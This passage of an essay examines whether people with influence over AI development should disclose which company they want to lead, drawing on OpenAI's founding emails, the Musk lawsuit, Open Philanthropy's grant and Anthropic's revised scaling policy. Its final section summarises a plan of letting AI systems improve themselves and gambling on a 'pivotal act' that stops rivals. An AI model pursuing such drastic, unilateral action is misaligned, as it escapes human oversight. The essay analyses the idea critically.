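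This matters for AI because many people with a favourite believe that the alternative could be a disaster. Someone who thinks company B would probably kill everyone could appeal to Hooker's exception as easily as to Sidgwick. But in the soldier's case the *disclosure* causes the disaster. To justify silence, a funder who favours A therefore has to show both that B's victory would be terrible and that naming A would make that victory more likely, by enough to outweigh what people lose by not knowing.

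Hooker's critics de Lazari-Radek and Singer think that if a justified secret comes out by bad luck, then in at least some cases the person who kept it ought to "encounter a hostile public reaction", because otherwise people would stop taking the rule seriously. Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, objects that this separates blame from wrongdoing. On their view, the Sidgwickian funder was right to hide his preference for A, and everyone who finds out is right to condemn him. Hooker argues that if blame should follow the public rules, then those rules are probably what makes an action wrong.

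He concedes that the case for holding everyone to one code is less convincing in a world with a single genius and a million people who can't cope with complexity. His theory is for people of roughly similar intelligence, which describes funders and the public well. A funder may know far more than most voters about how AI companies behave, but could tell them, and they could understand it.

Nobody in this debate shows that the powerful must always give their real reasons. A chapter of *Secret Government* looks in Williams's work for an argument that public officials must never hide their real reasons, and finds none that succeeds. But even Sidgwick's defenders treat secrecy as an exception that needs a special reason. So the third premise is best understood as a presumption that people with power over others should be open about how they use it unless they can show that openness would do serious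 harm.

### The secret ballot

Voters help decide who governs everyone else, but a democracy with a secret ballot doesn't make them say how they voted. Few people think elections would be more legitimate if voters had to disclose their votes. So people can sometimes justify a preference while hiding it.

A democracy publicly justifies the practice of secret voting. Secrecy keeps a landlord from punishing tenants for how they voted, and keeps a candidate who buys votes from checking that he got them. Everyone knows the rule and the reasons for it, and the voters could change it. Nobody needs to hear each voter's reasons, because every vote counts the same and one vote hardly ever decides an election.

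Legislators, by contrast, usually vote publicly. They represent other people, who can't judge them without knowing how they voted.

An employee of a frontier developer has a good claim to the secrecy that protects voters. One such employee didn't sign Tegmark's statement because he feared for his career, and publicly preferring a rival company could harm a career just as much. A foundation that gives away hundreds of millions of dollars has a weaker claim, because its choices count for far more than one vote, few people are in a position to punish it, and the people its grants affect can't vote it out.

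The secret ballot also protects only the vote itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether the arguments for secret voting differ from those for secret deliberation, and they seem to. A voter who tells nobody how she voted asks nothing of anyone, but if she urges her neighbours to support a candidate, they may reasonably want to know whether she works for him. Similarly, a researcher who hopes that A wins can keep that to herself, but she should mention it if she testifies to a legislature that A's safety plan is the best.

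### A citizen, a researcher, a funder, a chief executive and a minister

How much a person owes the public depends on how far their choices can change who leads and on whether anyone else can stop them.

A citizen who wants Anthropic to reach advanced AI first, and who buys its products and votes accordingly, has no more power than her neighbours, so she can keep her preference private for as long as she likes.

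A junior researcher has a little more influence, since good engineers are scarce, but she doesn't decide what her company builds or when it releases it. She is also easy to punish. But if a government hires her to compare the companies, she has the kind of professional duty to speak up that Carson described.

The presumption of openness begins to matter with a large funder, who may be able to shape a whole field by deciding which companies' problems get solved, though nobody elected him. He has the right to spend his own money, but the risk still falls on other people, as it does when Saunders's Alice uses hers. He should at least say that he prefers some actors to others and that this affects his grants. Whether he should also name those actors depends on what effect that would have.

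The public would learn little from a chief executive's announcement that he wants his own company to win, and more from knowing when he would stop wanting that. Saunders thinks anyone in the race should write down the conditions under which they would stop racing. One is a lead so long that they don't need to go faster. Another is a change in the company or its rivals that makes its own victory less desirable. OpenAI once made such a promise in its merge-and-assist clause, which said that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. Saunders thought the clause seemed mostly unrealistic.

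A minister has the most to explain. If she hands out contracts or export licences to keep company A ahead, her preference becomes government policy, carried out with public money and the force of law. She is also the most likely of the five to have a real security reason for silence. Saunders accepts that governments sometimes need secrets, but he wants a specific threat backed by current intelligence, rather than a general fear that enemies might find out. He also suggests getting round the need for secrecy by asking people about hypothetical situations before they arise. A minister could ask a legislature today whether the state should ever back a single company, and on what conditions, without revealing any plan to do so.

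The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, shows why the reason for secrecy matters. The project was kept secret from most of Congress. According to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, this was partly for fear that Congress would cut off the money, and the Soviet Union found out anyway. To that extent, the secrecy kept the project from people who had the authority to end it, but not from a rival.

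### Which public, and what does it get to decide?

Saunders's first principle is to seek authority for risky decisions that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow. Since the risks of AI are global, he would ideally include people outside the United States. He wants at least some of the decision-makers to have no money or power at stake. He also doesn't fully trust those who have worked hard to make a system safe, because it is hard to think clearly about how something might go wrong after putting years into it.

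He also warns against handing power to people nobody can hold to account. Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to take the atomic bomb seriously because they feared Germany would build one. By the end of the war they had no say in its use. Szilárd petitioned President Truman to let Japan hear and answer the terms of surrender before any bombing, but the petition never reached him. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail. People who help an AI company get ahead because it is careful today could likewise find that it has changed and no longer listens to them, when it would be too late for anyone to challenge their original judgment.

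Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks it is a mistake to try to be accountable to everyone. He argues that the larger the audience, the simpler the principles it can hold someone to. He also says that organisations that try to be accountable to "the public" become secretive. When someone misunderstands a statement, the organisation says less, so people know less and misunderstand more. Eventually the organisation speaks only through a public relations department.

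This could happen with leadership preferences. For example, a funder says, "If nobody can stop the race, I would rather A won than B." A newspaper reports that he is backing A, opponents of the race call him a traitor, and the following year he says nothing. Habryka would rather have a small group of trusted people examine an organisation closely, as auditors and boards do, while the public can see how the group works.

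Habryka's account of how organisations go quiet is plausible, though he offers it as an observation, not a study result. The weak point of his remedy is that somebody has to choose the small group and make sure it has power. OpenAI had such groups, and Saunders describes how they failed. Its Safety Advisory Group could advise on whether a model was safe enough to release, but the chief executive could overrule it. The company also pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, by threatening to take away shares that could be worth millions of dollars. If a member of the group had dissented, the company could have fired them and then used such an agreement to keep them quiet.

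A public body might do better, because neither the company nor its funders would choose the members. An early version of SB 1047, a Californian bill on AI safety, would have created one, called the Frontier Model Division. Saunders criticises Anthropic for getting it removed from the bill. Anthropic had objected that the division's mandate was vague and that it might end up pursuing a political agenda. Saunders admits that it could have worked badly, but thinks a responsible company would have tried to improve it.

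Another response to Saunders was that he should have put less weight on authority and more on informing people. On this view, if the public knows what AI systems can do, how companies decide those systems are safe and what protection whistleblowers have, ordinary pressures will prevent many of the worst mistakes without a vote. Saunders agreed that he had perhaps been too idealistic about broad authority, but he still wanted to know whether decision-makers were trying to include more people at all.

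*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* takes a similar position. It calls for companies to publish their best internal test scores and their case that the public is safe, and to give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to the models they use internally. The same small group would still make the decisions, but many more people could find its mistakes. One commenter replied that this wouldn't give humanity a real say, because nobody knows how to combine the wishes of billions of people faithfully. If developers tried to set up a democratic process, the commenter expected the American government to take it over, or its result to be close to random.

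That is a serious objection to asking everyone's permission, but a much weaker one to telling them who is working towards which outcome, because people can use information without first agreeing on anything. A researcher can turn down a job, a foreign government can open negotiations, and a journalist can ask why a minister's favourite company keeps winning contracts. These people need to know about preferences as well as test scores, since a minister's preference helps them predict what she will do next.

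### What an opinion poll can add

Saunders suggests measuring public opinion directly, instead of assuming that governments represent it on matters the public has never debated. A poll can do this cheaply, because a random sample of a thousand people will usually give the share who hold an opinion to within about three percentage points. Deciding what to ask, and whom, is the difficult part.

Someone can answer yes to both "Should our country lead the world in AI?" and "Should companies slow down?", because a country can lead a slow race. A newspaper that reports only one of those answers will make the public look either keen to race or opposed to it. If "Which company do you trust most to develop advanced AI?" doesn't include "none of them" as an answer, people who want nobody to build it have to pick a company or be left out of the results. A better question would present the choice that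 decision-makers face, such as "Would you accept a higher risk of an accident to make it more likely that an American company gets there first?"

Who is polled matters just as much. Fewer than one in twenty of the world's people live in the United States, so even a perfect poll of Americans leaves out most of those who would bear the risk. The survey of AI researchers that Alexander cites is useful evidence about the danger, but it can't replace asking the people who would be affected.

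A good poll could refute an official's claim that the public wants one company to win. But a majority in favour of that company wouldn't authorise the official to help it in secret. People who answer a poll aren't making a binding decision, and they can't withdraw their support if the company changes. They may also lack the facts that would matter most to them. If a government is already secretly helping the company, for example, they may answer on the assumption that it gets no such help.

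## Whether stated preferences make strategic bets accountable

A strategic bet is an action, such as making a grant, investing or taking a job, that commits substantial money or time and succeeds only if a judgment about actors is right. For example, a foundation makes a strategic bet when it gives millions of dollars to an AI company because it expects that company to be careful. The people who bear the risk have reason to examine that judgment before the outcome is known, and to remember afterwards who got it wrong.

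To hold people accountable for a strategic bet, others need to know which actor they prefer, why, what alternatives they compared it with, and what evidence would change their minds. "We want Anthropic to win" gives only the name. The speaker might think Anthropic is the most careful company, want an American winner, or own shares, and different facts would count against each reason.

Whether a bet looks good depends on the alternative it is compared with. Someone might agree with a foundation that Anthropic is safer than OpenAI and still think its money would have done more good spent on a treaty. And unless the foundation says in advance what would change its mind, it can explain away each piece of bad news.

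### "Someone other than Google"

OpenAI began as a bet of this kind. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to say he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, Demis Hassabis's laboratory, the year before. Altman suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would receive start-up-style pay if the project succeeded.

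The email states a conditional preference and the alternative that motivated it. It doesn't explain what was wrong with Google or say who the "someone" should be.

The public announcement that December introduced a nonprofit research company that would try to benefit humanity as a whole and would encourage its researchers to publish. The founders said they wanted to be near the front because, when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory that cared more about a good outcome for everyone than about its own interests. But they didn't mention Google, the company they were trying to beat, or Altman's view that nobody could stop the technology.

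They also had an unannounced plan to become less open. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruitment, but that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI. Musk agreed. A scientist who joined because of the openness would have wanted to know about this plan.

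By 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company to pay for computing power, and Musk wanted control of it. On 20 September Sutskever wrote to him and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. He said that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that he and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis would create one. He therefore thought it was a bad idea to set up a company that would let Musk become a dictator instead. Sutskever also asked Altman why he was so keen to be chief executive, and whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. He left the board in February 2018.

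So two years after agreeing on who shouldn't win, the founders still hadn't agreed on who should be in charge if they won themselves.

The public found out because they fell out and Musk sued in February 2024, accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. OpenAI defended itself by publishing some of the emails, including the one about sharing less, and Musk's lawyers later filed many more as exhibits in federal court. The case also exposed parts of Brockman's personal journal, according to Law360, which reported that authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright had asked for the rest. The record is unusually frank, but it is selective because each side released what helped its own case.

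### Where the lawsuit stands

The trial didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to reject Musk's claims because he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed. To be in time, each claim had to concern harm that came after a cut-off date in August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

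Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* describes how Musk and OpenAI disagreed about when the alleged betrayal had happened. OpenAI said that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he didn't know of it, until 2023, when Microsoft invested \$10 billion and OpenAI removed the cap on its investors' profits. Musk was a founder who had given \$38 million and had his own copies of the emails. If the founders had written down in 2015 what would count as abandoning the mission, a court would have found the date much more easily.

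Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal commentary, follows the case to mid-August 2026, when it was still going. Musk had said he would appeal but hadn't filed a notice of appeal, and the judge hadn't yet issued the separate final judgment Musk needed to appeal at once. His remaining claims are mostly about competition. He and his company xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of shutting out rivals, for example by restricting OpenAI's investors from backing competitors. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is so fierce. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition and interference with its business, which Musk and xAI deny. On 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). xAI did file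 an appeal that summer, but in a different case about trade secrets.

OpenAI's lawyers argued at the trial that the company had to restructure to compete in the expensive race against Google DeepMind, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals \$134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports. The 2015 announcement had not mentioned this rival, but the lawyers used it to justify changing what the announcement promised.

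### What people could have checked in 2015

If the founders had published Altman's reasoning along with the announcement, critics could have attacked its first step, that nobody could stop AI. Altman offered no evidence for this in the email. In 2015 only a few companies were seriously trying to build AGI, so it was a good time to ask governments what they thought.

Critics could also have asked whether a second laboratory would make Google more careful or just make it hurry. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, judged in 2022 that OpenAI's effect on the world came almost entirely from making AI more capable, and that this effect was clearly bad. He thought the same of DeepMind, according to notes that his colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up. If Soares is right, Altman compared the wrong things, because "someone other than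 Google" would be developing AI alongside Google rather than replacing it.

Even without hindsight, recruits and donors could have asked how long the openness would last and who would control the result. The founders were asking the second question themselves within two years.

Disclosure might still have changed nothing. A published reason can help people judge a bet, but they need some power over the person making it to stop it. Musk knew far more than any outsider, yet neither his threat to stop funding OpenAI nor his lawsuit had made it return to its original structure by August 2026.

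### A grant with its reasons attached

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the funder where Joe Carlsmith later worked, granted OpenAI \$30 million over three years and published a long explanation. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended mainly on this partnership, and much less on what OpenAI would do with the money.

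Open Philanthropy also admitted to an earlier disagreement with OpenAI, which had emphasised distributing AI widely when it launched. Open Philanthropy had thought this might turn out to be dangerous if some discoveries had to stay secret, but it no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Readers could use these facts to argue that Karnofsky was too close to OpenAI to judge it.

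But Open Philanthropy didn't say whether it would prefer OpenAI or DeepMind to reach advanced AI first. The grant doesn't reveal the answer either, because a board seat could be worth having even at the company a funder trusts least. Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant was also vague about what would count as failure.

Even so, people could judge the bet by whether it gave Open Philanthropy the influence it had hoped for. That influence was enough to remove OpenAI's chief executive but not to keep him out. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat.

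In his notes, Soares was happy that OpenAI had had people like Karnofsky and Toner on its board, even though he thought OpenAI did more harm than good. Since Open Philanthropy had said that its case depended on influence, a critic can ask specifically whether a board seat did enough good to make up for whatever the money did to speed up the race. Nobody could have questioned the founders about their own bet in this way in 2015 without seeing their emails.

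### Asking developers what would make them stop

In 2022 Rob Bensinger reported in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* that Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed with OpenAI's newly published plan for aligning AI but strongly supported its decision to publish one. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their own plans.

Their main argument was that writing down a plan forces a developer to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where it can notice that two conflict or that one has turned out to be false. Outsiders can then compare plans, which gives developers a reason to compete for the most sensible one. They thought a developer could be vague about details that would help others build AGI, or about ideas too strange to explain briefly, as long as the plan was more than a promise to be careful when the time came.

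Asking an organisation to publish its preference can reveal that it doesn't have one. Yudkowsky suspected that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan. Soares guessed that individual employees had plans but the organisations had never agreed on one. A commenter said they would be very surprised if either company had done little strategic thinking, but less surprised if it had no agreed view or clear document. OpenAI's founders were in much the same position in 2017, when they wanted to beat Google but disagreed about almost everything that would follow.

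A year later, in *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* (2023), Peter Barnett asked for something closer to a leadership preference. Some developers said that AGI might kill everyone and that they didn't know how to control it, yet they were trying to build it. Barnett thought this could be more reasonable if a developer believed that a less careful company would otherwise get there first, feared competition from China, or needed large models to learn how to align larger ones. He wanted each developer to tell the public and policymakers which reasons were its own, admit that its work was dangerous, and say that it would stop if those reasons no longer applied.

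Barnett drafted a model statement in which a developer says that it wishes it didn't have to build AGI and would strongly consider stopping if it observed certain things. He left a blank for these observations, which are the hardest part to write, and asked that they be specific and verifiable. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI had already published its reasons for building AGI but not what would make it stop, and doubted that developers really wished they didn't have to build it. OpenAI had, however, promised to assist a rival close to AGI, which was a rare example of a published stopping condition.

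One objection is that candour puts a company at a disadvantage against its competitors. A commenter expected OpenAI to lose a lot of business if it announced a 10% chance that its technology would kill a billion people while Meta went on calling such talk fearmongering. The commenter thought companies wouldn't want to be seen buying from OpenAI, and regulators might go after it and leave Meta alone.

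Another commenter replied that the experiment had more or less taken place. Amodei had publicly put the chance of AI ending civilisation at about 25%, while Meta's chief AI scientist dismissed the danger. The commenter knew of no significant loss to Anthropic, and thought a page on a company's website was unlikely to do much more damage than its chief executive's interviews. The commenter also asked for an example of a company that had called for regulation of its industry and then faced restrictions its rivals escaped, but nobody gave one.

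Later events support the reply, at least among investors. Anthropic listed successfully on the stock market two months after Amodei called for a slower pace. But a promise to stop would hurt a company more than a warning about risk, because businesses that build products on its models can tolerate a pessimistic chief executive more easily than the possibility that he will switch the models off. A commenter suggested that developers publish their statements at the same time so that none would suffer for going first, though this might raise antitrust problems.

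### When Anthropic changed its conditions

Anthropic had published something like what Barnett's statement lacked. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards it had to have in place before its models crossed certain thresholds of dangerous capability. Someone who had bet on Anthropic because they thought it was careful could use the policy to check.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a third version, which Zvi compares with the old one in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and Anthropic would add only a little to the danger. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. As Zvi reads the new version, Anthropic is willing to cross a threshold *first*, unless its rivals explicitly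 commit to holding back, and even if the added danger isn't small. Anthropic said that, with so much competition, sticking to the old principle wouldn't make the world safer.

Karnofsky, who had joined OpenAI's board in 2017 and now worked at Anthropic, argued for the change. He thought specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals would work better.

Because the old text was public, anyone could compare the two versions and see what Anthropic had dropped. Newspapers reported that it had walked back its central safety promise. Zvi thanked the company for admitting this before it had broken the rule in practice, but thought it had broken promises that people had relied on. An engineer who joined because Anthropic had promised to stop could now reconsider working there.

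But publishing the promise didn't keep it in force. Anthropic had written the rule and could rewrite it, and nobody outside had the authority to object. Publication at most made a change embarrassing. Zvi thinks this was worth something, because Anthropic had a record of being reluctant to break its commitments, and he regrets losing that.

Oliver Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should never have published it. He thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, and that people were also right to hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Zvi adds that if a commitment depends on what rivals do, the company should make that clear at the start. The old exception barely did this. Anyone who publishes the conditions of a bet will mislead the people who rely on them if they wouldn't follow those conditions when that became difficult.

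The change also makes Anthropic's preference about who should lead more important. If a company is prepared to take a serious risk because its rivals are racing, outsiders need to know how much worse it thinks those rivals are, and why.

### One bet, stated two ways

Imagine that a foundation invests in Anthropic in January 2027 and publishes this explanation: "We support Anthropic because it takes safety seriously."

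It could instead have written: "If no treaty stops the race, we would prefer Anthropic to reach advanced AI before OpenAI, because we expect Anthropic to let outside testers finish before it releases a major model. We think there is a 90% chance that Anthropic will do this all year, and a 60% chance that OpenAI will. We considered spending the money on work towards a treaty, but we don't expect serious negotiations before 2030. If Anthropic releases a major model before the testers have finished and OpenAI doesn't, we will drop this preference. We will report in January 2028."

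Suppose instead that Anthropic releases a model in June while the testers are still working, OpenAI always waits for them to finish, and the United States and China start negotiating a treaty in November.

| What a reader asks in January 2028 | Vague statement | Checkable statement |
|---|---|---|
| Does the foundation still have grounds for its preference? | It can say so, since a company can take safety seriously and still make a mistake | No, by its own condition |
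| Was its reason correct? | It never said what taking safety seriously meant | No, it thought Anthropic more likely than OpenAI to wait for the testers, and only OpenAI waited |
| Should it have backed the alternative? | It named none | Perhaps, since it dismissed the treaty on a forecast that proved wrong |
| What should it do now? | Nothing in particular | Announce that it has dropped the preference, and look again at the treaty |

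Because the foundation gave percentages, readers can grade its forecasts more finely. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0. The foundation gets (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for Anthropic and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 for OpenAI, an average of 0.485. Someone claiming no knowledge either way, and so answering 50% to both questions, would have done better, with a score of 0.25.

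Two forecasts are too few to show that the foundation has bad judgment. Even if its 90% forecast was right, there was still a one-in-ten chance that Anthropic wouldn't wait. After twenty or thirty such forecasts, bad luck would be a much less plausible explanation for a poor record.

The checkable statement has gaps too. The foundation could insist that the June model wasn't "major", so it should have defined the word or named someone else to decide. A company could also let the testers finish every time and then ignore what they found, and the foundation would go on supporting it for a reason that no longer meant much. And if the foundation drops its preference for Anthropic, it doesn't have to prefer OpenAI, since it may conclude that neither company deserves its money.

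### Does going public make people stubborn?

A foundation that has announced its bet will look foolish if it backs out, so it may hold on longer than it would have in private. People behaved this way in a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw. Business students decided which division of a company should get research money, learned how it had performed, and then divided a second sum. They gave the most to a failing division when they had picked it themselves.

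Staw's experiment was about responsibility, though, and a person is just as responsible for a secret bet. A 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard comes closer to testing the effect of publicity. Students judged the lengths of lines while other people gave wrong answers. Those who had first written down and signed their own answers, expecting to hand them in, were much less likely to go along with the group than those who had written nothing. Students who wrote answers but expected to throw them away resisted about as well, so most of the effect seems to have come from writing the answer down. Writing it down also made the students more accurate, because the group was wrong. When a funder ignores his critics, a condition he published beforehand helps others tell whether he is being stubborn or is right.

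Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that people think more self-critically when they know, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinions they don't know. People who have to explain a decision they have already made tend to look for ways to defend it. A foundation would therefore do better to publish its reasons before it pays than to wait until a journalist asks for them.

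Bensinger would address the problem by making it more normal for people to change their minds in public. In the discussion of the 2022 challenge, he argued that people who heavily edit their statements tend to replace their real reasons with more respectable ones. He would rather people shared rough impressions and corrected them openly, and he invited readers to think less of MIRI if it had been wrong about Anthropic and DeepMind. A critic replied that MIRI's views carry weight even when they are mistaken, which discourages less prominent people from disagreeing. The same would be true of a large funder, whose applicants might take a tentative remark about Anthropic as an instruction.

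Anthropic's new policy is some evidence against the objection, since the company abandoned a well-known commitment despite the bad press. Anthropic's case also shows why the person who made a bet shouldn't be the only judge of whether to continue it. The students in Staw's experiment put less money into a failing division if someone else had chosen it than if they had chosen it themselves. A foundation could therefore have a colleague who had no part in the original decision read the January report and decide whether the condition for dropping the preference had been met.

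## What hiding or declaring a favourite does to the speaker's credibility

A foundation that publishes its reasons for backing Anthropic lets critics check them, but anyone who dislikes its next report can then dismiss it as the work of Anthropic's friends. If the foundation hides the preference and a journalist finds out, people will wonder what else it has hidden. Either choice can reduce a speaker's credibility, and the size of the effect depends on the audience.

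### The charge of working for a company

In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows' interest in distant catastrophes would lead to rules that suited the leading companies, and Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute that placed the fellows denied pushing any policy agenda.

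Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, that is, getting the government to write rules that hurt its competitors. Amodei replied that SB 53, a Californian safety law that Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than \$500 million in annual revenue, which would make it a poor way to hurt start-ups.

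The charge came back in autumn 2026, when Amodei asked for compulsory outside evaluators. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, claimed that the evaluators would come from a network of institutions controlled by Anthropic, its investors, Amodei's wife and roommate, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supplied much of the safety community's early money and staff. Doescher's *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (2026) argued from Anthropic's finances that the company couldn't afford to lose AI's "effective oligopoly". Analysts and former government evaluators were less hostile, telling the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to want public favour and a say in their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*,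 2026).

Many of the facts behind these charges are correct. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former director, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants, and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who later went to prison for fraud.

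These people have interests that could bias them, but that isn't evidence that anybody takes orders from Anthropic. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, points out that Moskovitz helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows at the Guardian and Fast Company. But someone frightened of AI might well invest in the company that seems most careful and also fund reporting on AI, without wanting the reporters to help the company.

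Wilcox's other example is weaker. He writes that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic looked spontaneous, but that a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. Even if that is true, the publicity seems unlikely to have been meant to help Anthropic, because, according to Fortune, Coxon used it to say that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety.

Anthropic has sometimes made the suspicion worse. In a 2025 interview with Wired, Daniela Amodei said she was no expert on effective altruism and didn't identify with the term. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum responded by listing connections to the movement, including her marriage and her brother Dario's early signing of its pledge to give away 10% of one's income, and accused the company of not being candid. She may have meant only that she doesn't use the label. But the connections were already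 public, and playing them down made it look as if she was hiding them.

Once listeners suspect a hidden motive, they may stop judging the argument. Siegler (2026), in *What if Anthropic is Right?*, wrote in August that many people had become certain that most or all of Anthropic's positions were purely self-serving. When the company raised doubts about open models, they took this as an attempt to protect its business from cheaper rivals. They had stopped asking the question in his title, even though a claim can help the person who makes it and still be true.

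### Is it lying to keep quiet?

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture attacked tactical silence in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had met many people in the safety community, business and politics who thought it would be great if progress towards AGI stopped. In public, these people took care not to say anything false, but they asked only for what seemed feasible because they were afraid of looking extreme. Leahy and Alfour still called them liars, arguing that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the intention. They also thought this silence was a terrible strategy, because if everyone who wants a halt hides it, each of them will think hardly anyone else wants one.

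Staying silent about a favourite isn't lying under Carson's conditions, because the speaker hasn't made a false statement. It can still be deceptive, as when a researcher who wants Anthropic to win knowingly lets senators believe she is a neutral expert.

In 2025 a LessWrong post asked safety researchers at AI companies to say publicly that they wanted the race to stop. The dispute that followed was about a halt rather than who should lead, but the reasons for silence are much the same. Some employees spoke up at once. One wrote that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone seemed really bad. Another, who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable, thought a global moratorium would be much better than the status quo. But he judged his own work probably good on balance because it was valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence,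 which is very nearly an open preference for who should lead. He added that he regularly said such things inside the company and didn't find that it hurt him much.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind refused to endorse the statements because he thought a ban was politically hopeless and didn't believe alignment was so hard that every other plan was doomed. But he said he would probably have kept quiet even if he had agreed with them. He expected that speaking out would either go unnoticed and achieve nothing, or annoy colleagues by causing trouble for the company and reduce his influence over its safety work. He told readers they could be suspicious of him, but asked them to remember that he might simply disagree with the statements.

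The DeepMind researcher's main opponent, who had written a book arguing for a global stop, said that elected officials notice when company researchers don't ask for one, and conclude that things can't be so bad. The researcher doubted that a handful of employees could change this when famous scientists had already spoken out. He would have been shocked if more than 50 company employees, out of thousands, made such a statement. His opponent thought 12 respected people in a single company would be enough to make the view easier to express there.

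They also disagreed about interviews. The DeepMind researcher said large companies generally let employees talk to journalists only if they trust them not to cause embarrassing headlines. An employee who kept calling the whole race insane would probably lose permission, though he expected a company to fire someone only for ignoring instructions. He admitted that podcast listeners might draw wrong conclusions if they thought he was speaking his mind fully. His opponent said a researcher who could keep his job only by leaving out something so important should consider resigning and saying why.

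The argument from influence is hard to test, because only insiders can see how much influence they have, and an insider who only wants to keep his salary could make the same argument. But by explaining publicly that company speakers hold back, the DeepMind researcher told listeners how to interpret him. A speaker who does that has less to fear from being found to hold back than one who pretends to speak freely.

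Speaking out can be risky. *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three researchers said OpenAI had fired them, and posted that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. Their account doesn't establish why the company dismissed them. Speaking out in a large group offers some protection, as the 1,224 employees who signed the July 2026 letter must have hoped. But their letter made a milder claim than the one the DeepMind researcher had doubted 50 people would make.

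### Anthropic's unstated plan

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, posted on LessWrong on 29 November, tried to infer Anthropic's intentions from its behaviour. CA23 concluded that Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. After that, it would let its AI systems improve themselves the rest of the way and gamble on a pivotal act, meaning a drastic use of a powerful AI that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one.

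CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed, but also one of the few complete plans anyone has for reaching lasting safety, and says it might be the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible. It also grants that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy, and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. One of its objections is that Anthropic probably won't have much of a lead to use. On current evidence, CA23 expects less than a month.

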